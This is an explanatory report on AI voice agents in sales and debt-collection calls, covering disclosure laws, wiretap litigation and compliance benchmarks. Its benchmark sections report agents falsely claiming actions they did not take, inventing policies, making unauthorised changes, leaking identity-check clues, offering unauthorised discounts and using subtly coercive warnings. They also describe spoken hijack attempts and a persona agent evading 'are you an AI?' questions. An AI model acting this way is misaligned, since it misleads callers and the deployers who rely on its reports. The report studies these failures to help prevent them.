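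If the agent tells Maria that an offer to settle for half the balance ends at midnight, but Northgate would take the same amount next week, the statement is false. If the agent offers 50% off when the hospital has authorised only 20%, Northgate can keep the promise and bear the cost, or break it and leave Maria with a false statement to sue over. The agent may also misstate the balance, which Regulation F specifically forbids.

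Threats are harder to control because their truth depends on the company's plans. A collector may not threaten any action that it cannot legally take or does not intend to take. "We may have to take you to court" is common in collection calls, and a model could easily produce it. But if the hospital never sues over bills below $1,000 and Maria owes $600, the threat breaks the rule. The agent would need to know the hospital's policy on lawsuits. It would also need to know the age of the debt, because Regulation F forbids a collector to threaten a lawsuit once the legal time limit for suing has passed.

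Similar rules apply to warnings about credit reports, wages and arrest. A collector may suggest that a debtor will lose wages or property only if taking them would be lawful and the collector or creditor intends to do so.

Human collectors also invent deadlines and exaggerate threats, which is why Congress banned these practices in 1977. The new risk is that a deployer can increase the pressure in every call by editing a prompt, as the Thai sales team did. A similar edit to an AI debt collector's prompt might well produce more false urgency, although the Thai study did not measure this.

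The FDCPA's ban does not apply to creditors collecting in their own names, but federal law forbids banks from deceiving their customers. In sales calls, the Telemarketing Sales Rule prohibits threats, intimidation, and false statements that induce people to buy.

A deployer can reduce the risk by limiting what the model may decide. Ordinary software can supply the offers open to each debtor, with exact amounts and real expiry dates, and the model can choose among them. When the subject is lawsuits, credit reports or wages, the agent can use fixed sentences that a lawyer has approved for that type of account, or say nothing. A filter can also check each reply before the agent speaks it, though this adds a short delay.

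Reviewing transcripts finds mistakes only after the debtor has heard them. The collector would then have to correct them by letter, or by email if the debtor accepts email, because it must wait seven days after a conversation before calling again.

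## Telling people that a machine is speaking and recording

The federal call rules do not require an AI caller to disclose that it is an AI. An agent that names the business, offers an opt-out and, on a collection call, says that it is collecting a debt can meet its disclosure duties even if the person called thinks it is human. The FCC acknowledged in a proposal published in the Federal Register (2024) that its rules require callers to identify themselves on artificial-voice calls but not to disclose their use of the technology.

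General law against deception fills part of the gap. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), the FTC Act will often require a company to disclose that it is using a chatbot if consumers do not expect one and knowing about it would probably affect what they buy or do. State bans on deceptive trade work the same way. But an agency has to prove both points in each case, and the standard gives a company planning a campaign little guidance on what its agent must say, or when. Lawmakers have started to write more specific rules, which differ considerably.

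### The FCC's 2024 proposal

In August 2024, six months after it ruled that AI voices are artificial, the FCC proposed defining an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call or text in which software processes natural language and produces the voice or words that the person receives. The definition mentions large language models, so it would plainly cover a conversational agent that places calls, but it would not cover software that answers a customer's call.

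Under the FCC's proposal, callers asking for consent to artificial-voice calls would have to state clearly that these may include AI-generated calls. A signed agreement to receive sales calls would have to authorise AI content specifically. The agent would also have to disclose at the beginning of each call that the call uses AI-generated technology. The FCC asked whether consents that companies already held should remain valid, permanently or for a limited time, and whether the disclosure should include a special tone or an on-screen badge. It also asked whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other robocalls from the same company.

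The proposal would also help people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice on the phone. Under current law, someone who types words for software to speak may need consent before calling a friend's mobile. The FCC proposed to exempt such calls from the consent and identification rules, on landlines and mobile phones, as long as they contain no advertising. Callers would not have to prove a disability or limit the number of calls they make. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the soundboard ruling, in which the FCC gave no weight to the fact that a person chooses what the machine plays. The agency asked how to resolve this without giving telemarketers a loophole. A deployer could not use the exemption because it covers only individuals.

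The FCC appears not to have adopted any of this. Softcery's *US Voice AI Regulations 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, reported that the rule was still not final in May 2026, and the agency's later robocall orders did not include it. No commissioner dissented from the 2024 notice, according to its title page, and Brendan Carr, who issued a statement with it, is now chairman. Under him the agency has mostly loosened the call rules. It also took comments on letting political groups use AI voices without consent, but a spokesperson said in October that no order was planned, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

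The FCC has shown more interest in where human call-centre workers are located. In March 2026 it asked whether the communications providers it regulates should have to disclose a call centre's location during each customer interaction (FCC, 2026). If it adopts only that proposal, a phone company's customers will have a right to know which country a worker is in, but not whether they are speaking to a person.

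If the FCC adopts a final rule on AI calls, a requirement to disclose the AI during the call would be easier to defend in court than a requirement to disclose it when obtaining consent. Congress told the FCC to set technical and procedural standards for systems that transmit artificial-voice messages, which gives the in-call disclosure a fairly firm legal basis. The consent disclosure resembles the limits that the Eleventh Circuit struck down in January 2025, because it would add a condition that the words "prior express consent" do not contain.

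### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *QUIET Act* (2025) would require anyone who makes a robocall and uses AI "to emulate a human being" to disclose this at the beginning of the call or text. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, notes that "robocall" would include calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice, so the duty would cover AI agents that place calls, even if the person called didn't ask. The bill would also double the maximum fines for people who use AI to impersonate someone for fraud or other harmful purposes. Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it.

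As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *QUIET Act* (2025) lists no action on the Senate bill since its referral to committee in December 2025, and Congress Docket lists none on the House version since its referral in February 2025. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act faces the same deadline. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced it in July 2025 (GovInfo, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, 2025). According to Senator Gallego's office, workers would have to disclose a call centre's location or its use of AI, and transfer customers to a US centre on request. The bill is about customer service, so it may not cover cold sales calls. Industry analysts expect it to create more problems than it solves (Mitchell, *The US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, 2025).

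### State laws

With Congress inactive, the states have become the main source of disclosure rules. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) counted 13 states that had enacted or substantially updated AI laws since its previous newsletter. Most such laws deal with areas like companion chatbots, hiring, and health care, and only a few cover businesses' calls to consumers.

Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generally requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only if a person clearly and unambiguously asks. "Am I talking to a real person?" counts, but "You sound odd" probably doesn't. For members of licensed occupations, an AI agent must disclose itself aloud at the start of the call if, for instance, it collects health or financial data or gives advice that people could rely on in a major decision. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation,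 but the state cannot penalise a business whose agent discloses itself at the outset and throughout.

A deployer that follows the Utah rule relies on its software to answer honestly every time someone asks whether it is an AI. An agent instructed to stay in character as "Ashley" may treat the question as an objection to overcome. Separate software can detect the question and play a fixed answer, but announcing the AI at the start of the call is simpler and meets most of the requirements for Utah's safe harbour.

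According to Taft's *The Big Long List of U.S. AI Laws* (2026), Maine bars businesses from using a chatbot or other computer technology in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human, unless the business gives clear and conspicuous notice. The business must give this notice even if the consumer does not ask. The statute covers all trade and commerce, so it should apply to collection calls as well as sales. DLA Piper adds that a plaintiff need not show that anyone was actually misled. New Jersey's law requires disclosure at the start of the interaction but covers only the sale or advertising of merchandise and real estate. It also appears to define a bot as an automated online account, so a telephone seller could argue that it does not apply.

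California's original bot law also applies only online, and only to people who intend to mislead. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

A second California statute, *Public Utilities Code section 2874* (current text at Public.Law), does cover telephone calls. It requires a human to speak before an "automatic dialing-announcing device" plays its message. The human must state the nature of the call, identify the business, ask whether the person consents to hear the message and, since 2025, say if the message uses an AI-generated voice. This could suit a company that also wants to rely on *Howard*, because the greeter asks for permission before the machine speaks. It suits a debt collector badly, because the greeter must state the nature of the call before anyone has confirmed who answered.

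The statute may not cover conversational agents, however. A California State Assembly analysis quotes its definition of the device, which must be able to send out "a prerecorded message". An agent that composes its sentences during the call has no such message. The history of the 2024 amendment also helps the deployer. Perez, writing for an Assembly committee, warned that extending the definition to artificial voices could affect legitimate robocalls, and the committee recommended a disclosure instead. A plaintiff can reply that an AI voice made for the announcement is exactly what legislators had in mind. Taft reads the law broadly, as covering calls with AI-generated voices or messages, and a cautious deployer would do the same. A 2026 Vermont Legislature bill copies the California wording, so it has the same problem.

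California's newest law applies regardless of the equipment used to place the call. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the act, which the governor signed on September 28, 2026, and which should take effect on January 1, 2027. A business with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably think the chatbot was human, the business must also clearly disclose that it is a chatbot, in the medium of the conversation. Customer service includes sales-related service to prospective customers, so an outbound sales agent probably counts. Collection calls are less clearly covered, and the act exempts hospitals' communications about billing.

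When a customer asks for a human, the same act requires these businesses to try in good faith to connect them to one within 15 minutes, or to offer an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but consumers cannot sue under the act.

Pennsylvania's new telemarketing law bans deception but does not prescribe a disclosure. It took effect on October 18, 2026, according to Convoso's *Pennsylvania Telemarketing Law Takes Effect October 18, 2026* (2026). TCPAWorld's *PENNSYLVANIA SB 992* (2026) explains that telemarketers may not use AI-generated messages to mislead consumers or misidentify their own names. An AI agent that introduces itself as Ashley and lets people assume she is a real person risks violating that ban. Some other AI laws reach few callers. The Texas disclosure duty binds only government bodies,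 and Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act requires notice mainly where automated systems help make consequential decisions about people.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act puts the duty to disclose on providers, the companies that build AI systems. They must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. A platform that sells a lifelike voice agent therefore cannot leave disclosure to its customers as an optional setting. A company that builds and uses its own agent counts as a provider and has the same duty.

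The article has applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted that summer, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but appears not to have postponed this one. National authorities can fine violators up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small companies.

The article doesn't distinguish between sales and other calls, so an agent that calls only to remind people of their debts still has to disclose that it is AI. The article also applies to any provider that puts such a system on the European market, wherever the provider is located.

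The table compares the measures.

| Measure | What triggers the duty | When and how | Outbound calls | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC proposal (not adopted) | Any AI-generated call | When asking for consent, and at the start of each call | Yes, and only those | Not settled |
| QUIET Act (bill) | A robocall in which AI emulates a human | At the start | Yes | Fines; doubled for harmful impersonation |
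| Utah | A clear question, or a high-risk licensed service | On request, or aloud at the start | Yes | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | AI that a reasonable consumer may take for human | Clear and conspicuous; no set moment | Yes | Remedies under state trade-practices law |
| New Jersey | A bot used to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate | At the start | Doubtful for telephone calls | Civil penalties |
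| California, section 2874 | A device that plays a prerecorded message | A human announces it first | Yes, but conversational agents are doubtful | Utilities regulator has jurisdiction |
| California, AB 1609 (from 2027) | A large business's service chatbot that could pass for human | Clearly, in the same medium | Probably, for sales | $5,000, then $10,000 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI that interacts directly with people, unless obvious | By the first interaction | Yes | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

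The strictest workable rule for a company that calls people in many places is to disclose at the start of every call that a machine is speaking and recording. The remaining objection to this rule is commercial.

### What disclosure does to a call

In the best-known study of disclosure, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive tightly scripted sales calls from a chatbot or from human staff. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it used the same script.

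Disclosure did less damage when it came later in the call or when the customer had used AI before. Because prior experience with AI made a difference, the 80% figure may not hold today. Few people in 2019 had held a conversation with software that worked well, and more than a billion people now use AI.

Experiments from 2025 suggest that people do not always respond worse to AI when they know about it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, telling some that AI had written it and others that a human expert had. Nearly all believed the label, but it did not significantly affect how much they changed their minds. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company that interviewed 70,000 job applicants by phone. When applicants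 could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% chose the AI.

Neither result carries over easily to a sales call. The first group read text and had nothing to buy, and the applicants wanted the conversation, whereas a person who picks up a sales call usually doesn't. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports, by contrast, that across 13 experiments people trusted others less when those others disclosed using AI for their work. In the Chinese lending study by Choi and colleagues, the AI caller was both recognisably synthetic and limited to prepared scripts, so its weaker results cannot separate the effect of knowing the caller is a machine from the effect of the scripts. A sales agent that says it is a machine probably still loses some customers today, but how many is uncertain. A deployer could find out at little expense by randomising the timing of the disclosure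 among people who have consented, where the law allows later disclosure.

Opponents of mandatory disclosure can cite Luo and colleagues' finding that customers hung up on a bot because they were told it was one, even though its service was as good as a proficient human's. A debtor who does the same may miss a payment plan that would have helped. Compulsory announcements also take up the first seconds of a call, which already have to fit identity and opt-out notices, and criminals who clone voices will ignore the requirement.

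The same figure is the strongest argument for disclosure. If knowing that the caller is a machine changes four out of five purchases, the fact matters to buyers, and the FTC would need to prove materiality in a deception case. Buyers may have poor reasons for refusing, but the law generally lets people decline to deal with a caller for any reason. Disclosure also lets them decide how much to tell the caller. Against criminals, a disclosure rule would at least let regulators act on an undisclosed AI call without first proving fraud.

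An announcement takes about two seconds, so the burden is small unless lost sales count, and those sales are lost because customers act on true information. The case for a rule like Utah's, which requires disclosure only when someone asks, has weakened because it protects only people who are already suspicious, and fewer people become suspicious as AI voices improve.

### When the platform is a third party to the call

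An agent has to process what people say, and usually a company other than the deployer does the processing. That company's servers may also keep the audio or the transcript. Federal wiretap law normally requires only one participant's consent, which the deployer can give itself. California and about a dozen other states require everyone's consent, at least for some recordings. The most relevant provisions of the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 are section 631, which prohibits third parties from intercepting communications in transit, and section 632, which prohibits recording or eavesdropping on confidential communications. People can sue for $5,000 per violation, as ZwillGen notes, which is ten times the basic sum under the TCPA.

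A party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so a section 631 claim depends on whether the platform is a party. California courts have used two tests. Under the "extension" test, a platform that only serves the business is treated like the business's tape recorder, not as a third party. Under the "capability" test, a platform is a third party if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes.

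In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a federal court in California applied the capability test to a voice agent in August 2025. According to Wilson Sonsini, Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza and gave her name, address and card details to ConverseNow's AI assistant, believing it was an employee. ConverseNow's website advertised that its system learned from millions of live conversations a month, and its privacy policy mentioned using caller data to improve its products. The judge held that these statements made it plausible that ConverseNow was a third party, and refused to dismiss the case. The judge also rejected the argument that nobody expects a pizza order to be private, because Taylor's included payment details.

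The ruling only allowed the claims to proceed, and Taylor had placed the call herself, but the reasoning does not depend on who dialled. If a collection agency's agent phones a Californian and the platform keeps the conversation to train its models, the debtor can make the same claim about a more sensitive conversation. If the agent combines speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis from several vendors, the same question arises for each vendor that receives the audio or transcript.

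Another federal court in California took the same approach in November 2025 in *Valencia v. Invoca*, where the software only analysed calls between customers and a company's staff. The court held that the capability to use the data was enough and let the claims continue (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*).

*Lisota v. Heartland Dental* went the other way in January 2026. Heartland supports dental clinics, and its phone provider, RingCentral, allegedly transcribed and analysed patients' calls with AI without telling them. A federal court in Illinois agreed that secret listening was a real enough injury to sue over. But it dismissed the claim, because the federal Wiretap Act exempts interceptions by a communications provider in the ordinary course of its business, and AI analysis was part of the service that RingCentral sold.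 The plaintiff had brought no state claim, and the court left her free to try again. [In a voice-agent case the exemption may be harder to claim, since a platform that only supplies the software might not count as a communications provider.]

Farley and Saladrigas expect future suits to cluster in places with a state wiretap law like California's. The complaints reported in October 2026 fit that forecast. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, in which a woman phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached SoundHound's voice agent. The agent allegedly transcribed her words, collected her card number and kept the data to improve SoundHound's models. She sued in state court, under state law only. She had heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", but argues that it did not tell her an AI company was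 listening for its own purposes.

*Chamberlain v. Granola* concerns a meeting notetaker that other participants cannot see. The plaintiff relies on an exception in the federal act under which one party's consent is no defence if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or tort, and cites the alleged breaches of state law. If courts accept this argument, a deployer's consent would protect its platform less than it seems to. In July 2026, a court dismissed the complaint in *Thele v. Google*, which concerns AI features in Gmail and other services, because the plaintiffs could not identify any personal information that Google's AI had accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended the complaint. A debtor who read out a bank account number to an AI agent could identify such information.

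California legislators considered removing most of this exposure and decided not to. An early version of SB 690 would have ended private wiretap suits over conduct with a "commercial business purpose", according to Fenwick, but it stalled. The version the governor signed in 2026 limits only suits over certain online tracking, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) confirms that private claims under sections 631 and 632 survive.

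Wilson Sonsini advises companies to have the agent announce at the start that it is an AI assistant and is recording. They should also either bar the platform, by contract and in the software's settings, from using conversations to improve its products, or disclose that a third party operates the agent. Some courts may require both the restriction and the disclosure. Under the capability test, a contract that forbids the platform from using the data this way is valuable evidence, but a platform that still could do so may have to argue about what "capability" means.

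A sales agent calling California could combine the notices like this: "This is SLR Holdings LLC, calling with an AI assistant. Press 9 or say 'stop calling' at any time to come off our list. We record this call, and VoiceCo, which runs the assistant, processes and stores it." The business's name and the opt-out come first because the FCC's rule specifies where they must appear.

Some people will object to being recorded but be willing to talk. A human caller can switch off the recorder and continue. An AI agent can stop storing the audio, but it still has to send the person's words to the software that interprets them. If the person refuses that too, the deployer has to transfer the call to an employee or end it.

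## How reliably voice agents follow call rules in tests

An agent must apply many of these rules during a conversation, where it can mishear a refusal, reveal a debt to the wrong person or skip a disclosure. Several relevant tests appeared in 2026. A Thai study tested an agent against the procedures that a debt-collection law requires. The others mostly used company policies that resemble call rules, such as checking a caller's identity before discussing an account.

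### An agent limited to approved sentences

*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, October 2026) describes a debt-collection agent that cannot compose its own speech. If someone other than the debtor answers, Thailand's Debt Collection Act forbids the collector to reveal the debt and lets it ask only how to find the debtor. Once the debtor is on the line, the collector must give its own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. Creditors add their own requirements, such as a limit on repeated requests for payment and a code that records how the call ended.

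At each turn, the language model picks entries from a catalogue of sentences the creditor has approved, which had 57 entries in one typical deployment. Ordinary software then fills in details such as the balance from the account records and speaks the sentence. A lawyer can read everything the agent could say, and the agent cannot threaten a lawsuit if the catalogue contains no such threat. The software also blocks the account lookup until the person has confirmed their name.

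The model can still choose an approved sentence at the wrong moment or skip a required step. To train it, the researchers wrote each creditor's procedure as one machine-readable file, which they used to generate the model's instructions, tool limits, training examples and tests. They turned eight basic procedures into 340 variants with different identity checks, tool names and payment-request limits. They set aside every variant of one basic procedure and trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 2,506 simulated conversations from the remaining 297 variants. They chose a small model because it fits on a client's own hardware, and collectors want to keep personal data on their premises.

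The test used 43 scripted calls under four procedures the model had not seen, three for debt collection and one for another kind of call. One debt-collection procedure belonged to the family the researchers had set aside. A call passed only if the agent passed every check.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All calls passed | 15 of 43 | 40 of 43 |
| Calls passed, procedures related to the training set | 7 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
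| Calls passed, procedure from the unseen family | 8 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Checks on what the procedure requires, such as using the right tools and recording the right outcome | 67–71% | 93–100% |
| Checks on what the customer said, such as entering details correctly | 97–100% | 100% |

Training mainly improved how well the model followed the procedure, because it already handled the customer's side of these scripted conversations well. An untrained model three times the size passed 37 of the 43 calls, so the training matters most to collectors that need a small model.

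In all three calls that the trained model failed, its speech was acceptable but it did not record the outcome the procedure required. That would be a serious fault in an agent that schedules its own calls, because the scheduler uses the outcome to decide whether to call again. The perfect score on the other 22 calls is also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that failed one call in ten would still pass all 22 about 10% of the time.

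Because one file generates both the training and the tests, a mistake in it can teach the model the wrong behaviour and then reward it. The researchers audited the files and the material generated from them and found 11 defects, eight of which their scoring had already exposed. One of those eight made the agent break Thai law by disclosing the balance to an unverified person in about 1% of the generated conversations.

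The scoring missed the other three defects. Three procedures treated a customer's silence as a successful outcome, and three used data fields as scratch space. In 441 of 970 recorded calls, the generator wrote its internal notes into a field meant for customers. If a US collector's procedure for asking permission to call again had the silence defect, its agent would treat silence as consent and still pass its tests.

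The results do not show that the agent complies with Thai law. Each file contains one creditor's reading of the law, and software could check only 8 of the 35 constraints in a typical procedure. The other 27 were written instructions to the model. The test did not cover calling hours or frequency, and it used text, so the agent never had to understand speech.

### Agents that compose their own sentences

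Most commercial voice agents compose their replies freely. In July 2026, *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues) tested 11 of them on a fictional bank's card-support line. Six ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and the others included OpenAI and Google models that take in and produce speech directly. Simulated callers phoned each agent 300 times. The share of calls handled correctly ranged from 43% for a system built on Nvidia models to 71% for one built with the open-source framework Pipecat.

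The bank's instructions let the agent look up an account to check the caller's answers, but not reveal anything until they matched. The agents passed all 33 calls in which someone tried to use a branch manager's authority to bypass the check, and 32 of 33 in which the caller spoke instructions meant to hijack the model. They did much worse when callers fished for information, passing only 11 of 33 calls in which the caller repeatedly failed the check and 13 of 33 in which the caller asked which answer was wrong. An agent that refuses to act but reveals which detail was wrong helps an impostor on the next attempt. A debt collector's agent faces a similar problem when a housemate answers and asks whether the call is about the debtor's credit card.

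Agents also skipped required steps under pressure. The bank required them to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. They passed 13 of 33 calls when an impatient caller tried to skip the offer, and one call when a caller expressly demanded a replacement without a freeze. A debtor who says "just tell me what this is about" similarly pressures a collection agent to disclose the debt before it has checked who is speaking.

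Meyer and colleagues also found at least 27 cases, across 10 of the 11 agents, in which an agent's statements did not match its actions. One agent told a caller it had cancelled a pending replacement card when it had not. An agent could likewise say "I've taken you off our list" without having done so.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, May 2026) tested 12 systems in simulated airline, human-resources and IT-support calls. A language model acting as judge found at least one policy violation in 61% of the conversations. Agents often made changes without the caller's explicit authorisation, or invented policies. The rate ranged from 28% for a system built on GPT-5.4 to 88% for GPT-Realtime-mini. However, the GPT-5.4 system finished only 66% of its conversations, and an agent that stalls early has fewer chances to break a rule. The policies were the companies' own, so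 the 61% figure does not estimate how many calls would be illegal.

Agents often passed a scenario on one attempt and failed it on another, so a deployer learns little from one successful demonstration. Some also stopped responding after short answers. In five of the seven systems that chain separate speech recognition, language and speech-synthesis models, more than half of the conversations that timed out did so after the caller had said fewer than five words, and a request such as "Stop calling me" is that short.

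### When the agent must also recover money

*Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced DebtBench, a test in which 16 language models negotiated in text with 1,000 simulated debtors, whose personalities were based on real collection conversations in China. The test measured how much money the models recovered, whether the debtors could afford the repayment plans, and how satisfied the debtors were likely to be. It did not score legal compliance, so it gives only indirect evidence of how models behave when they have to both recover money and follow the rules.

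Most of the models reached an agreement in fewer than 75% of conversations, though GPT-4o did so in 89%. Many offered excessive discounts to secure a deal. Some also sounded subtly coercive, for instance by stressing legal consequences without acknowledging the debtor's distress. The discounts can break the rules on false statements if the creditor has not authorised them, and so can the legal warnings if the creditor does not intend to sue.

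The researchers then trained their own model, DebtGPT, to pursue both recovery and a good experience for the debtor. It reached agreements in 84% of conversations, compared with 73% for the model they started from, and the debtors' satisfaction score rose slightly, from 7.17 to 7.29 out of 10. The two goals did not conflict in this simulation, but high satisfaction doesn't show that an agent followed the rules, because a debtor may be pleased with an agent that invented a deadline.

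The recovery scores also reward persistence, because a conversation that ends without an agreement counts as zero recovery even if the debtor has told the collector to stop. Training an agent on such a score alone would teach it to keep negotiating with people who refuse. A deployer could avoid this by counting a promptly honoured refusal as a success.

### Coded limits and judged rules

Ordinary software can enforce a rule that depends only on data such as the time, the phone number or a count of past calls. In a second test, *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to identity checks. Simulated customers phoned a utility's billing line with two to four requests each. Software compared their details with the account, showed the agent only whether they matched, and blocked every account tool until they did.

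The researchers placed 4,200 calls to 14 voice systems in late September 2026. In 99.0% of the calls they could score, the agent did not use an account tool or disclose anything before the check succeeded. The agent made the correct changes to the account, which required understanding the customer, in only 54.8%. Grok Voice handled the most calls correctly overall, at 44.7%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.8 Live at 40.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Live 1 at 39.2%. A Pipecat system running GPT-4.1 mini came last at 17.3%.

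The gap between 99.0% and 54.8% overstates the advantage of code, because an agent that did nothing would pass the identity rule. The card-support and utility tests also used different tasks and agents, so they are not a controlled comparison of the two ways to protect an account. Still, an agent is much less likely to leak facts that the software has not given it.

Code alone cannot establish who is on the line, because it relies on what the agent heard. The utility's software accepted names that sounded alike, and 1,027 calls passed the identity check only because of this. A stricter match would keep out more strangers but also reject more customers whose names the agent had misheard.

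The table applies the same division to call rules. A suppression list is a list of numbers that the dialler must not call.

| Rule | What code can guarantee | What depends on understanding speech |
|---|---|---|
| Calling hours | The dialler never calls outside the permitted hours at any recorded location | Noticing that someone has moved, is travelling or finds a time inconvenient |
| Call counts | The dialler never places an eighth call in seven days about one debt | Knowing whether a conversation covered the debt, which starts the seven-day wait |
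| Refusals | The dialler never calls a number on the suppression list | Recognising a refusal, so that the number goes on the list |
| Disputes | The scheduler holds a disputed account until an employee reviews it | Recognising "that isn't my debt" as a dispute |
| Who has answered | The model receives no account details before the identity check | Hearing the answers correctly and noticing that a different person has come to the phone |
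| Disclosures | The agent plays the approved wording at a fixed point | Noticing that the person has switched to another language |

The guarantees in the middle column hold only if the code and its data, such as time-zone tables, are correct. Most of the rules also need information from the last column. For example, a suppression list doesn't protect someone whose refusal the agent missed. Opting out by key press avoids that problem, but many people will say what they want instead.

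### What 99 per cent accuracy leaves

Suppose an agent handles 99% of refusals correctly. If 100,000 people ask it to stop, it mishandles 1% of those requests:

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 people still being called.

If a deployer made seven unlawful artificial-voice calls to each of 1,000 people, statutory damages at $500 per call would total $3.5 million.

Many of the 1,000 would refuse again. If each mistake were independent, only about ten people would remain after a second refusal, and probably nobody after a third. But some mistakes have causes that persist between calls, such as a person's accent or a television that is always on. Bogavelli and colleagues found that systems with separate speech recognition completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks on average when the caller had a French accent, and 19 points fewer with café noise added. Models that process speech directly lost no more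 than 5 points on average. In the utility test by Meyer and colleagues, background television cut the share of calls handled correctly from 38.7% to 8.6%, and some agents answered the broadcast. Someone the agent has misunderstood once is therefore more likely than others to be misunderstood again, and needs a way to reach an employee.

Small tests can easily miss an error rate of 1%. An agent that mishandles one refusal in 100 would get through 43 test refusals without a mistake about 65% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a deployer would need about 300 test refusals without a failure, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. Simulated callers make tests of that size affordable, but the results apply to live calls only if the simulated refusals resemble real ones.

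### Whether software can audit the calls

The 1,000 missed refusals would look like ordinary calls in the deployer's records, so someone has to review the conversations to find them. *INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether language models could do a similar review. It used transcripts of 50 real calls that an AI agent had placed to US health insurers in early 2025 to check patients' drug coverage, and 1,000 synthetic transcripts. Six small OpenAI and Google models had to find the passage for each required step, such as identifying the patient. In a separate task, they received the passages and judged whether each step had been done properly.

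Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at judging the passages. On the real calls, its overall verdicts were correct 88% of the time on whether the agent had obtained the required information and 96% of the time on whether the agent had followed the procedure. It was much worse at finding the passages, marking 73% of the steps exactly but getting every step right in only 4% of the calls. The other five models never got every step right in a call. Larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, improved the results only modestly.

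The 4% figure understates how well the models would find refusals. A call has about ten steps, and with a 73% chance of marking each one exactly, a model has about a 4% chance of getting them all right. A mark that is off by one turn could count as a failure, but someone looking for a refusal needs only its approximate place. Exact positions matter more for checking order, such as whether the agent mentioned the debt before confirming who had answered.

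The models also read transcripts, and no reviewer can find a refusal that speech recognition left out of the transcript. To catch these refusals, the deployer would have to run different speech recognition on the audio or have people listen to it.

Narrow questions seem to produce better audits than broad ones. In a trial run of the utility test, Meyer and colleagues compared a language model's verdicts with those of a rule-based program. The two agreed on 76 of 88 calls when the model judged general written criteria, and on 85 when it answered explicit checks with evidence matched to each one. A deployer could therefore ask the model "Did this person ask us to stop calling?" instead of "Did this call comply with the law?" People should also listen to a random sample that includes calls the software passed, because reviewing only flagged calls would not reveal refusals the software missed.

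### Simulated callers, live calls and human callers

Apart from the 50 insurance calls, all these tests used simulated customers. Bogavelli and colleagues had seven people review 50 of their simulated conversations, and the reviewers judged all 50 realistic. But the simulated callers spoke only English and did not systematically interrupt, although people often interrupt sales and collection calls. In the utility test, Meyer and colleagues discarded 305 of the 4,200 calls because the simulated caller had departed from its script. The agent had failed in 54% of the calls that the simulated caller judged successful. Like the simulated callers, real customers cannot see a company's records, so a low complaint rate doesn't show that an agent is recording refusals correctly.

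AI agents could do better on live calls than in these tests because the utility researchers deliberately chose difficult combinations of requests, and because deployers can tune an agent for its job. They could also do worse, because callers in the customer-service tests wanted help and stayed on the line, whereas someone who receives an unwanted sales call may mutter two words and hang up. The scores therefore can't predict how often an agent would break the law on live calls. They are better evidence of weaknesses that recur across products, such as leaking information during identity checks and falsely claiming to have done something.

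None of these studies measured how often human callers break the same rules. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because two finance professionals carried out the same simulated negotiations as the models. The professionals' agreements recovered 98.5% of the debt on average, against 87% to 96% for the models, which made more unsuitable concessions. However, the study compared the deals they reached, not whether they followed call rules. The earlier Thai telesales study also compared human and AI calls, but its scorecard left out those rules.

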